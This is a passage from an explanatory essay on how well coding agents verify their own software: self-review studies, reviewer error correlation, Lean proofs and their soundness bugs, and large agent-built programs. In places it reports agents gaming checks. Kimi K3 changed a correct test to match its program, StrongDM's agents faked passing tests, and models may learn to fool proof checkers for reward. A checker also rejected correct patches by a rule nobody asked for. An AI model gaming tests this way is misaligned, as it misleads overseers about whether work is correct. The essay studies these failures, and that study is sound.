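Simply demanding a tougher review did much less. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) let an agent submit a patch, then told it to act as a hostile reviewer and assume the patch was wrong. The agent had to work out the correct result from the bug report before looking again at what the code returned. They warned it not to infer the expected answer from the current code, which is close to the mistake Kimi K3 made with the metal bar. The agent could repeat this audit up to three times.

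The agent that audited its own patches solved 184 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 189 for a single attempt without an audit, and took more than four times as many steps. Between 78 and 85 percent of the audits changed no code. Good instructions don't guarantee a good review, but a better model might use the same instructions better, since the one tested, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is small and far behind the current leaders.

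A method that gave the agent new evidence worked better. The agent wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and the harness ran it once with the patch and once without. If the script passed both times, it had not reproduced the bug, so the harness gave the patch no credit. The harness used the results to decide where the agent should look next and when to stop. The method solved 264 issues, compared with 234 for an agent that made eight attempts, and took about half as many steps. Without the run on the unpatched code, it solved 237.

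Like FrontierCode's trial of agents' tests on the old code, this comparison can't detect a lax test. An agent whose script was as lax as the maintainer's refund test would get full credit for Patch A. Mohsin and colleagues addressed this in training, with a system that altered the agent's patches to produce wrong versions, confirmed they were wrong using the benchmark's own tests, and rewarded the agent for writing tests that caught them. In the refund case, this would favour a test for exactly $10.00.

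After training, the agent solved 43.0 percent of 270 held-out issues at the first attempt, up from 31.9 percent. An earlier stage, in which the model imitated good runs, accounts for 3.3 points of this increase. The agent's tests also became more accurate on a fixed set of patches, rejecting 87.4 percent of the wrong ones, up from 70, and accepting 80 percent of the right ones, up from 68. The median number of explicit checks of a result per test rose from 0 to 11.

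Two comparisons suggest that better judging contributed to the gain. When the untrained model wrote the patches and the trained one only checked them, the share of solved issues rose from 31.9 to 36.5 percent. Without the deliberately wrong versions in training, the full system solved 38.1 percent of issues instead of 43.0. The trained model was less reliable on unfamiliar mistakes. Its tests caught 91 percent of faults of the kinds used in training, but 74 percent of the wrong patches that other systems had produced while trying to fix an issue.

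### Checkers that refuse good patches

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that write a checker before seeing any patch tend to reject too much, whereas the agents in the finite-element study accepted too much. The researchers gave agents the usual description of a task and asked for a program that could judge any proposed solution. Of the 222 tasks, 47 came from SWE-bench Verified. The researchers ran the checkers for these 47 on 190 correct patches, including alternatives to the original fix, and 444 wrong ones, which ranged from doing nothing to faking signs of success.

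On these code tasks, GPT-6 Astra's checkers accepted 78.3 percent of the correct patches and rejected 97.5 percent of the wrong ones. Kimi K3 did about as well. Across all 19 models, checkers accepted an average of 40.2 percent of correct patches and rejected 90.6 percent of wrong ones. A high rejection rate alone proves little, because a checker that rejects every patch would reject all the wrong ones. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed across all kinds of task, at least 88 percent of each model's mistaken rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution they received.

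For example, one of Astra's checkers, written for a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, rejected any patch that changed a file called `__init__.py`. Nothing in the task forbade changing that file, and all four correct patches changed it. The agent had tested its checker on one good patch and one bad one, and got the right verdict on both. But the good patch changed a different file, so the test didn't exercise the faulty rule. More tests of the same sort wouldn't have helped, because the agent wrote its test patches on the assumption that a correct fix wouldn't change `__init__.py`.

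In three other runs with different settings, Astra wrote checkers that judged all 14 patches for this bug correctly. So it can judge these patches, but not reliably. More reasoning doesn't dependably fix this. Raising Astra's reasoning setting from low to high slightly improved its balance of right and wrong verdicts on code tasks but barely changed it overall.

Writing a checker is harder than checking a single patch, because the checker has to allow for every acceptable solution. People also make mistakes when writing checkers. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from published benchmarks and dropped 45 because the existing checkers or answer keys were faulty. In 35 of those, the checker had counted skipped tests as passes.

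### What a second reviewer adds

Some firms already have agents review other agents' patches. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the patch, or as another reviewer.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 patches are correct, and a reviewer rejects 80 percent of the wrong ones but also 10 percent of the correct ones. The reviewer accepts 630 correct patches and 60 wrong ones, so 60/690, or 8.7 percent, of the accepted patches are wrong. A second reviewer with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, accepts 567 of those 630 correct patches and 12 of the 60 wrong ones. The share of accepted patches that are wrong falls to 12/579, or about 2.1 percent. If the second reviewer always repeats the first's verdict, the share stays at 8.7 percent.

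Most real cases will be somewhere in between. If a reviewer misses a bad patch with probability *m*, and the correlation between two such reviewers' verdicts on bad patches is *ρ*, then both miss it with probability

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.12, so 36 of the 300 bad patches get through instead of 12. If the same correlation applies to the good patches, about 5.7 percent of the accepted patches are wrong.

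The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how useful the measured reviewers would be.

| Reviewer | Right patches accepted (%) | Wrong patches not rejected (%) | Wrong patches among those accepted, if 70% are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reviewer | 90 | 20 | 8.7 |
| Mohsin and colleagues' model before training | 68 | 30 | 15.9 |
| The same model after training | 80 | 12.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra's checkers on VerifierBench code tasks | 78.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

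Astra's figure somewhat overstates its performance, because Yin and colleagues constructed the wrong patches, and real mistakes may be harder to spot. Astra also refuses 152 of the 700 good patches. Results also depend heavily on how many of the incoming patches are right. If only 100 of the 1,000 are right, the trained model accepts 80 right patches and 113 wrong ones. In Mohsin and colleagues' evaluation, only 41.7 percent of the patches it accepted were right.

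*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reported less favourable results when it tested models as code reviewers. Lenient models accepted most of the wrong code, and strict ones rejected about half of the correct code. If the next request builds on code with one unverified mistake, the agent's chance of failing that request rises by 18 percentage points on average, nearly tripling. When the existing code has been verified, agents build on their own code almost as well as on code written by people.

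Researchers have measured shared errors mostly outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. If two models both chose wrong answers at random, they would choose the same one a third of the time. The tested models matched considerably more often than that, especially if they came from the same developer or were both accurate. Choosing two accurate models therefore doesn't make their mistakes independent. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions and found more shared wrong answers than expected by chance, although the excess was clear for only two of the three.

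*AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked* provides similar evidence from a small experiment in which two Claude models tried to fix 21 real bugs from Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on nine and Claude Opus 4.7 on eight, and all eight were among Sonnet's nine. If the failures had been unrelated, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 3.4 (9 × 8/21). Even very different models would share some failures because some bugs are harder than others, but these two also made similar mistakes. One task was to stop users from deleting a build while it was running. Sonnet added a check to a single command, but the fix belonged in the central delete function that every deletion goes through.

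Human programmers make the same errors as each other too. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers separately wrote programs to the same specification. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this partly to the programmers reading ambiguous parts of the specification in the same way.

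A second agent is more likely to help if it never sees the first agent's interpretation of the task. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that the second agent can pick up a misreading from the first agent's code, explanations or tests. The paper leaves open whether a fresh start with the same model is enough or a different model is needed.

Hamdi and colleagues tried both at once, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. One model wrote the program, and the other wrote tests from the specification. The tester could run the program but not read its source code, and only the tester could approve a submission.

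In one run, Fable's first program matched the exact solution almost perfectly for a block under uniform stretching. Astra tried other loads and shapes, and several tests failed. Astra then moved every point on the block's edge by the same distance. The inside should have moved equally far, but it didn't. Fable traced the problem to a wrong derivative, and the corrected program passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the independent evaluation.

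When Astra wrote programs and Fable tested them, 92.9 percent of submissions were correct, compared with 82.4 percent when Astra wrote programs in one go. When Fable wrote and Astra tested, 88.2 percent were correct, barely more than the 87.1 percent Fable achieved in one go. The study didn't test either model as a single agent that could run code, so part of Astra's improvement may have come simply from being able to run code. The testers approved 16 wrong programs out of 170.

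### Where the expected result comes from

Language models can sometimes judge whether a code change is sufficient. Astra's checkers told correct patches from wrong ones far better than chance, though they checked only behaviour, which is not everything a maintainer cares about. A much smaller model got better at the same job through training. Hiding the bug report or running the old code for comparison also made a large difference, which shouldn't have happened if language models lacked the ability in principle.

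For the most part, the models only compared code with a standard that people had set. Engineers wrote the finite-element specifications, users wrote the bug reports, and the training relied on the benchmark's tests to identify wrong patches. A defender of the argument can raise this as an objection, but human reviewers also depend on users and colleagues to tell them what a program is for. Comparing code with such a standard is a large part of judging it, and Irwin said models couldn't do this.

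The finite-element failures suggest that the comparison is hardest when the agent has no expected result to compare with. The agents could run their programs on any shape, but the correct answer is fairly easy to work out for a perfect cube and much harder for a distorted shape. This may be why some agents tested only the cube or settled for checking general properties such as symmetry. Kimi K3's misread parameter is a similar problem, because its program did what the agent intended but the expected result was wrong. In the Jenkins failures, by contrast, the agent knew that nobody should be able to delete a running build, but it didn't understand the program well enough to see every way someone could.

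Patch B shows the limit of improving this kind of checking. A model using RETRACE would probably infer that the patch makes refund lines add up to the amount paid, which matches the complaint. A script that reproduces the missing cent would fail on the old code and pass on the new. A tester from another company, working only from the complaint, would also expect $10.00. The patch would pass all three checks, and a careful person with the same information would approve it too, because that information doesn't include the accounting system's rule.

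## A compression library proved correct, and the bugs found outside the proof

A formal proof shows that code satisfies a specification for every input the specification covers, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone chose. An engineer or an agent writes the specification and the argument in a precise language, and a program checks every step, so the result doesn't rest on a reviewing model's judgment. The earlier calculation that Patch B's refund lines always add up to the amount paid was a small, informal proof done by hand.

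Lean is one such language. People use it to write programs and to prove theorems about them. A fairly small program called the kernel checks the proofs. The kernel contains no information about what a compression library or a refund is for, but if it works properly, nobody has to trust the agent that wrote a proof, or even read the proof. Formal proof therefore gives the strongest support to the reply that good checks can replace understanding the program.

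### Rewriting zlib

zlib is a compression library written in C and built into countless systems. It shortens data by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones and by giving common symbols shorter codes. In February 2026 Kim Morrison, who works for the nonprofit organisation that develops Lean, had Anthropic's Claude rewrite zlib in Lean. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay on the website of Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, describes the work. Claude first wrote a plain, readable version, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then stated and proved theorems about that version, and began writing a faster one and proving the two equivalent. Claude had no special training in proving theorems and needed little human guidance.

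The project, lean-zip, took about 660 sessions of the coding agent Claude Code and 653 merged pull requests between 19 February and 22 April, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026). Varun Pant, who leads formal verification teams at Amazon Web Services, said in a talk, *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026), that the proof was 32,000 lines long.

The main theorem is much shorter. For every sequence of bytes *d* and every compression level *k*,

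size(*d*) < 2³⁰ ⇒ decompress(compress(*d*, *k*)) = ok(*d*).

In words, anyone who compresses less than a gibibyte of data (2³⁰ bytes, a little over a billion) and then decompresses the result gets back exactly the original. The "ok" means the decompressor returns data rather than an error. Testing could not establish this, because there are far too many possible inputs to try.

The size limit comes from the proof, not the zlib format. Programmers often show that a Lean function will stop by giving it "fuel", a counter that goes down at each step. Claude chose a size limit that guaranteed enough fuel to finish the proof. By June, Lean's developers had presented a version in which the caller sets the maximum size.

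### What a useless program would satisfy

The following program also satisfies the theorem:

```python
def compress(data, level):
    return data

def decompress(data):
    return data
```

It returns every input unchanged at every compression level, so it never makes a file smaller. (A real version would wrap the result in "ok".) The specification leaves out a requirement that seemed too obvious to write down, as did the one for Brian Cantwell Smith's factoring program, which returned 1 and 14.

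A program that reversed the bytes when compressing and reversed them again when decompressing would also satisfy the theorem, though no other zlib program could read its files. The theorem covers only data that the library itself has compressed, so a decompressor could satisfy it and still crash on a damaged file or on a valid one from another program. The theorem also doesn't cover speed or memory use.

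lean-zip isn't useless in any of these ways. It passed zlib's tests, and Claude proved further theorems about parts of the format. But the main theorem alone doesn't rule out the useless programs, so a reader who sees only "proved correct" could easily assume too much. *lean-zip*, the project's own description by Morrison (who goes by kim-em on GitHub), warned in March that the functions for decompressing data in a stream had no built-in limit on their output. Someone could send a small file that expands until it fills the machine's memory. The package also offers the original C library as an alternative, and no theorem about the Lean code applies to that.

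### A hundred million attempts to break it

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, a programming-language researcher, tested how the verified library would stand up to an attacker. Gopinathan removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the C library, then gave the remaining code to a Claude agent (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 2026). Gopinathan hid the proofs from the agent, fearing that it would give up too early if it knew about them.

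The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that run code on many altered inputs to find crashes. They covered compression, three kinds of decompression and the reading of two archive formats, and ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 test files by hand, modelled on past attacks on zlib, and used tools that detect invalid memory access.

No memory faults were found in the code written in Lean, which the agent called "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed". By contrast, the maintainers of zlib, the C original, fixed a fault in 2026 that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte space. *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists the fault as affecting every zlib version from 1.2.8 to 1.3.2.

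The absence of these faults is probably due more to Lean itself than to the theorem. Lean makes the programmer either prove that a position in a list exists or handle the case where it doesn't, which prevents most of them even without a proof that decompression reverses compression. Many other modern languages would have prevented them too. The theorem guarantees that the decompressed data is right, and a fuzzer that looks for crashes is also a poor test of that.

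The experiment did turn up two bugs. The first was in the code that reads ZIP archives. An archive has a header that gives the size of each compressed file inside it. The attack works like this:

1. Someone makes a ZIP file of only 156 bytes whose header gives a size of several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes.
2. The archive reader takes this number and asks Lean for that much data, without comparing it with the size of the actual file.
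3. Lean tries to reserve enough memory, fails, and the whole program crashes.

The standard `unzip` program checks the number first. Claude had proved nothing about the archive reader, and the main theorem applies only to bytes already in memory, so the proof could not have caught this bug. An attempt to prove that the reader never requests more data than the file contains would have failed, which could have revealed the bug. But someone would have had to think of that property first, just as they would to write a test for it.

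The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that handles memory and files for every compiled Lean program. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, with the extra 24 for its own records. The computer holds this sum in 64 bits, so a total of 2⁶⁴ or more wraps round to a small number, as a car's odometer does. If the header gives the largest possible size, 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime computes

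24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps round to 23. It reserves 23 bytes, then tells the operating system to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of the file into that space. The contents spill into neighbouring memory, where an attacker may be able to use them to take control of the program. A 156-byte archive is again enough to trigger the fault, because the archive reader passes the number along unchecked.

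No theorem about lean-zip could have revealed this bug. In a Lean proof, a sequence of bytes is a mathematical object that always has room for its contents. The proof assumes that the C++ code reproduces that object. Engineers call everything a proof takes for granted in this way its *trusted computing base*. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time, and Lean's release notes for version 4.29.1 (2026) record a fix on 14 April. The runtime now reports that it is out of memory.

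Gopinathan compares the result with an older test of CompCert, a C compiler verified by hand. Random testing found bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified optimisations. In both cases proof worked very well where it was applied, and the remaining faults were in code next to or underneath the verified code.

### Twenty minutes for a harder theorem

Until recently, proofs took too much time for most programmers. The team that verified the seL4 operating-system kernel spent about ten times as long on proof as on design and coding, as Adam Langley recalls in ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). To see how much language models had changed this, Langley built a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format than zlib.

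The theorem concerned a table that Zstandard uses for decoding. Each row of the table, or state, stands for a symbol. The decoder outputs that symbol, reads a few bits, and adds them to a starting number to find the next state. Common symbols get more states. In Langley's small example with 16 states, the symbol B has five:

| State for B | Bits to read | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 to 7 |
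| 5 | 2 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 2 to 3 |

Together these ranges cover all 16 states exactly once, so exactly one B state leads to each possible next state. The theorem guarantees this for every symbol that can occur, and also guarantees that the table has the right size, that each symbol has the right number of states, and that the decoder can never jump to a nonexistent state. A fast decoder depends on all of these properties, but in most languages a programmer could only mention them in a comment.

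Several models could prove the theorem in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. They had to rewrite some of Langley's code to make it easier to reason about. Langley confirmed that Lean accepted the proofs and that they contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. The decompressor is ten times slower than the usual one. Langley also warns that proofs may be harder to manage in larger systems.

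This theorem also has a loophole, because it applies only when the function that builds the table returns one. A function that always failed would satisfy it. Langley's ordinary tests close the loophole by comparing the function's output with three sample tables from the Zstandard standard. A proof and a few tests can make up for each other's weaknesses, and together they take very little effort.

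### A compiler and its picture of the chip

A compiler is a more ambitious target. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a compiler for a small language. Claude Code wrote all of Axon's code and proofs under the supervision of Martin Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT. Rinard holds that nobody needs to audit or even look at the verified code.

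Axon translates a program in stages. Claude proved the basic translation correct for every program, but not the optimisations, which rewrite a program to run faster. Each optimisation instead produces a certificate, an argument that this particular rewrite preserves the program's meaning. A verified checker examines the certificate, and if the checker rejects it, the compiler keeps the slower version.

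Two months later Rinard had agents look for faults in Axon and repair them, as reported in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026). Certificates from one optimisation exposed a serious mistake. The optimisation stored two values in the same place while the program still needed one of them, so one overwrote the other. The checker rejected the certificates, and Axon produced no incorrect programs.

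Most of the other rejections were unnecessary. Of the 14 repairs in this part of the study, eight loosened a checker that had rejected valid certificates. Such a rejection only makes the compiled program slower. After each of these eight repairs, the agent had to prove again that the checker was sound.

The unverified parts did much worse. Claude had written one component to read program text and another to print it, and apparently nobody had tried them together. When the agents did, all 13,770,000 programs they generated in the first half hour failed, because the printer declared each variable on a separate line and the reader expected a single declaration.

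A subtler fault lay in Axon's model of the processor, the formal description of each machine instruction that the correctness proof depends on. Processors store numbers such as −2.5 as patterns of bits, and Axon's model compared these numbers by treating their patterns as whole numbers. This orders positive numbers correctly but reverses the order of negative ones, so that −2 comes out larger than −1. The proof was valid for a chip that compares numbers this way, which real chips don't do.

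To find such faults, the agents ran short random programs on both the model and a real processor. In the first half hour, the two disagreed on 82 percent of 8,200 programs. Five repairs to the model and the code that prints instructions eliminated the disagreements, and another 4,600 programs then produced none. When repairing the comparison fault, the agent also updated the correctness proof. The five repairs and a final check cost about $19 at published prices.

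### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer foresaw this kind of failure in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He accepted that mathematicians can prove things conclusively about an abstract program, because it is a mathematical object. But a running program also causes physical events in a machine, and nobody can establish by deduction alone what a physical machine will do. A proof shows only that the program will behave as specified if the machine behaves as the proof assumes, and whether it does must be tested by experiment. Smith had worried about the gap between a model and the world a program acts on, whereas Fetzer was concerned with the gap between the program and the machine that runs it.

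The article angered many computer scientists. Ten of them wrote to the journal to complain that Fetzer had distorted the practice and goals of verification. Many readers also thought he was attacking a claim that no serious researcher made. That is a fair complaint about his tone, but readers who make it are agreeing with his point. Engineers can also reduce what they have to assume by verifying the compiler and then the design of the chip. This removes real sources of error, though the physical chip may still be faulty. The best reply seems to be Lawrence Paulson's, that a model can be accurate enough to use even if nobody can prove it right.

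Axon supports Fetzer's point that a valid proof can rest on a false description of a machine, but it also shows why such a proof is useful. The description was written out precisely, so the agents could compare it with a real processor, find the instruction that differed and correct it within an hour. The proof also showed where errors were still possible, which helps in deciding what to test.

A proof of lean-zip covers every input, but it assumes an idealized machine, so it would miss a fault like the overflow in Lean's runtime. A fuzzer can find such a fault because its tests run on the real machine, with the real compiler and runtime, though each test covers only one input.

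### Proofs of false theorems

The trusted base also includes whatever checks the proof. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, in which Lean appears to accept a very short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The trick depends on `native_decide`, a feature that settles a step in a proof by compiling code, running it and accepting the answer.

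One of Lean's functions extracts a piece of a text. By its logical definition, the function should return an empty text when asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, but the compiled version returned the entire text. Trail of Bits could therefore prove from the definition that the result was empty, and prove by running the code that it wasn't. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

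The kernel was not at fault. A careful reader could have caught the trick, because Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and the list for this one showed that it relied on compiled code. Lean's developers already distrusted the feature, and one of them wrote in December 2025 that it was "well-known to have soundness bugs" (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report, and made the compiled function agree with its definition five days after it.

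Faults in the kernel are more serious, and several were found in 2026. In July Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, made with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The kernel had accepted the disproof because it failed to check one part of an unusual definition. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which the forum user skybrian excerpted, the developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan reported the cause.

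People can guard against such faults by checking a proof again with a separately written kernel, since a false proof then has to get past every checker used. But separate checkers can share mistakes, just as separate reviewers can. The checker lean4lean had the original fault because its author had copied that part of the official design. Kumar's proof also got past a slightly outdated version of another checker, nanoda, but only by exploiting a second, unrelated bug. In August the developers fixed more kernel faults, including one that OpenAI's internal models had helped to find. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs.

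None of this gives much reason to doubt lean-zip's theorem. The false proofs relied on contrived definitions or inputs, and an agent honestly working on compression is unlikely to produce one by accident. The worry is that an agent might do so deliberately, because developers train models by rewarding them when a checker accepts their proofs, and a model can learn to fool the checker. One of the two people betting on this question in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* expects it to happen with Lean, if it hasn't already. Kimi K3 did something similar on a small scale when it changed a correct test to match its program. Rinard looked for such cheating in Axon and its repairs and found none.

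### Who writes the theorem

If the kernel and the rest of the trusted base are correct, a proof establishes that code meets its specification. An agent can write the proof without anyone having to trust the agent. The proof does not establish that the specification captures what people want.

Models can write specifications. Claude stated the theorems about zlib, and Pant describes a routine in which an AI turns a plain-language request into a formal specification before it writes any code. People then review the specification or try it on concrete examples. CC similarly leaves people to decide what to prove and to "smell out a bad spec". In *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk from March, de Moura expects AI to draft specifications but thinks people will still have to read them and confirm "yes, this is what I meant".

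These are the opinions of experienced practitioners, none of whom measured how often models get specifications right. The nearest measurement is Yin and colleagues' *VerifierBench*, because a checker that must judge any proposed patch is a kind of specification. GPT-6 Astra's checkers rejected about a fifth of the correct patches, in one case because of a rule nobody had asked for. An agent also made mistakes in Axon's formal processor model, which agents could later correct because they had a real processor to compare it with. For most software, a specification has to be compared with what somebody wants.

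People can make that comparison easier by choosing specifications they can read. De Moura wrote a three-line program that applies a function to every item in a tree-shaped structure. It was obviously right, but it could run out of memory on a very deep tree. An AI used this program as the specification for a version without the problem. It wrote the new version and proved that it always gave the same result, in about 70 lines that de Moura didn't need to supervise.

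This works less well when the existing program doesn't make clear what its author wanted. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a programmer asked three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function into Python. The function adds one to an integer, and all three models wrote the obvious translation. But C doesn't define what happens when the integer is already the largest that fits, whereas Python produces a larger one. The original author may have known the number would never get that large, or may have relied on what one compiler did. A proof that the translation is right has to assume one or the other, and the C code doesn't show which is correct.

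De Moura's essay argues that trying to prove something exposes wrong assumptions, because a false one leaves a step that nobody can complete. In the refund example, this helps if the specification includes the accounting system's rule that every line must be exactly $3.33. A specification that requires only the right total accepts Patch B. If it requires both, no program can satisfy it, because no whole number of $3.33 lines adds up to $10.00, and an agent could prove that too. The shop would then know, before merging a patch, that it had to change the accounting rule or find another way to pay the customer the missing cent.

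## Large programs built with no person reading the code

Few programs have a specification precise enough to support a proof. Several teams have nonetheless let agents write very large programs without a person reviewing each change, and relied on running the programs to check whether they worked. These projects are the best evidence that language models can already keep writing, checking and correcting code until a large program works, which Conrad Irwin thought they couldn't do.

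### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. The goal was to compile the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. Each agent claimed a task by saving a file named after it, did the task, merged its changes with the other agents' and stopped. The harness then started a new session with no memory of the last one, so the agents kept notes on their progress and on approaches that had failed. No agent managed the others, and none had internet access.

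The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, and produced a compiler with 100,000 lines of Rust code. The compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three processor families. It can also compile the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passes 99 percent of the tests in most of the test suites that compiler developers use. Carlini estimates that doing the work by hand would have cost far more.

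Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the harness. He writes that an agent will solve whatever problem the tests pose, so the tests have to be nearly perfect or it will solve the wrong one. When hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Linux was harder to divide up because a kernel that doesn't start gives little sign of which part is at fault. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

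Carlini worked around this by using GCC, an established C compiler that already builds Linux correctly, as a test oracle. A compiler translates a kernel's thousands of files one at a time, and files translated by different compilers can usually work together. The harness therefore compiled a random selection of files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had translated its files without any faults that mattered. If it didn't, the agent switched some of those files back to GCC and tried again.

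Suppose a kernel has only eight files, and Claude's compiler mistranslates file 6. The search might go like this:

| Files given to Claude's compiler | Does the kernel work? | Files still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | no | 1 to 8 |
| 1 to 4 | yes | 5 to 8 |
| 5 and 6 | no | 5 and 6 |
| 5 | yes | 6 |

Random selection also gave the agents different bugs to work on. If Claude's compiler mistranslates ten files, and each file has a one-in-ten chance of being in an agent's selection, the agent has about a 35 percent chance of getting none of the ten (0.9¹⁰) and about a 39 percent chance of getting exactly one (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹). Most agents would therefore face at most one of these bugs at a time, and rarely the same one as another agent.

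Some faults appeared only when Claude's compiler had compiled both files in a particular pair. For example, one file's code might wrongly overwrite a value that the other file's code needs later, while GCC's version of either file happens to avoid the clash. The agents had to search for such pairs separately.

An agent could use this method to locate a mistake without knowing the correct translation. It needed only a crude test of whether the kernel worked and a compiler that everyone already trusted. The people who wrote the first C compiler had no trusted C compiler to use this way.

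### What the compiler couldn't do

Even with all optimisations on, Claude's compiler produces slower programs than GCC does with optimisations off. Claude's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The compiler fails on some projects, and Carlini says it can't yet simply replace an established one.

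On x86 processors, Linux starts by running a small piece of code in an old 16-bit mode, and this code must fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler made it more than 60 kilobytes long, so GCC compiles that part instead. The agents could clearly see from the size limit that their compiler wasn't good enough, but they couldn't fix it, so the failure was in programming rather than judgement.

Near the end, new features and fixes often broke things that had worked before. Carlini added stricter automatic checks to stop this, but later attempts to remove the compiler's limitations kept breaking other parts. Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had written a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

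Outside experts disagreed about the result. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner concluded that design and stewardship matter more once a machine can do the implementation. Leo de Moura was harsher, writing that the compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its tests and won't generalise. A compiler that relied on hard-coded values could hardly compile all of PostgreSQL, so this one must generalise to some extent. De Moura's criticism is more worrying for programs that nobody tried compiling during development.

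### Simulated copies of Okta and Slack

The security company StrongDM makes software that, unlike a compiler, has to work with other companies' services, such as Okta, which manages staff logins. In July 2025 it set up a three-person team to see how far agents could get if nobody wrote code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's rules, which forbid people to write or review code. Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on language models.

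McCarthy's experience contradicts Irwin's. McCarthy says that with earlier models, mistakes piled up over a long task until the program collapsed, but that with a version of Claude released in October 2024, long runs began to make programs more correct, as a tendency. Ten months after that release, Irwin described agents that got stuck and deleted everything. The two were probably giving agents different tasks and different amounts of help.

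StrongDM's agents made little progress without tests, and cheated when they had them. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returned "true", or by changing the test to match the code, as Kimi K3 did with the metal bar. So the team switched to what it calls scenarios, each of which describes something a user wants to do from start to finish. The team often keeps these outside the code that the agents work on. McCarthy compares this to the holdout set in machine learning, the examples that researchers keep out of training to test a model on later. The blog jmason.ie (2026) traces the idea to a 2003 method by the software tester Cem Kaner.

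A language model judges the results, because StrongDM's own products use language models and may have many acceptable outputs. The team calls its measure *satisfaction*:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed.

A high score can hide a serious fault. If 10 of 1,000 runs at the online shop involve a price that doesn't divide evenly, a program that gets every such refund wrong can still score 99 percent. Hiding the scenarios also helps less over time. If agents keep revising a program until it passes the hidden scenarios, they learn something about the scenarios from each reported failure, so the team has to keep adding new ones.

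To run the scenarios, StrongDM built simulated copies of Okta, Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. The copies imitate how each service responds to requests, including in unusual cases. The live services limit how many requests a customer can send, may treat heavy testing as abuse, and can charge for it. Some failures are also too dangerous to cause on purpose in a live service. With the copies, StrongDM can run thousands of scenarios an hour. It could, for instance, make the simulated login service fail halfway through removing a dismissed employee's access, and check whether that person can still get in.

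StrongDM's copies of services such as Okta and Slack are an explicit model of the code's surroundings. StrongDM needed them because its agents couldn't otherwise safely find out what their code would do to those services. The project therefore supports the premise that judging a change takes some model of the surroundings, but it weakens the inference that language models can't judge changes. The model of the surroundings can be a separate program that the agent runs, and then the language model's own knowledge of Okta matters much less.

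Thousands of runs can give strong evidence if the copies are accurate. If a program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each run, the chance that 3,000 independent runs all succeed is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so 3,000 clean runs would suggest a failure rate below one in a thousand. But Patch B would pass all 3,000 runs against a simulated accounting system that accepted any refund line. Someone has to keep comparing the copies with the real services, which their companies can change at any time. McCarthy doesn't report how often the copies were wrong or how many faults customers found.

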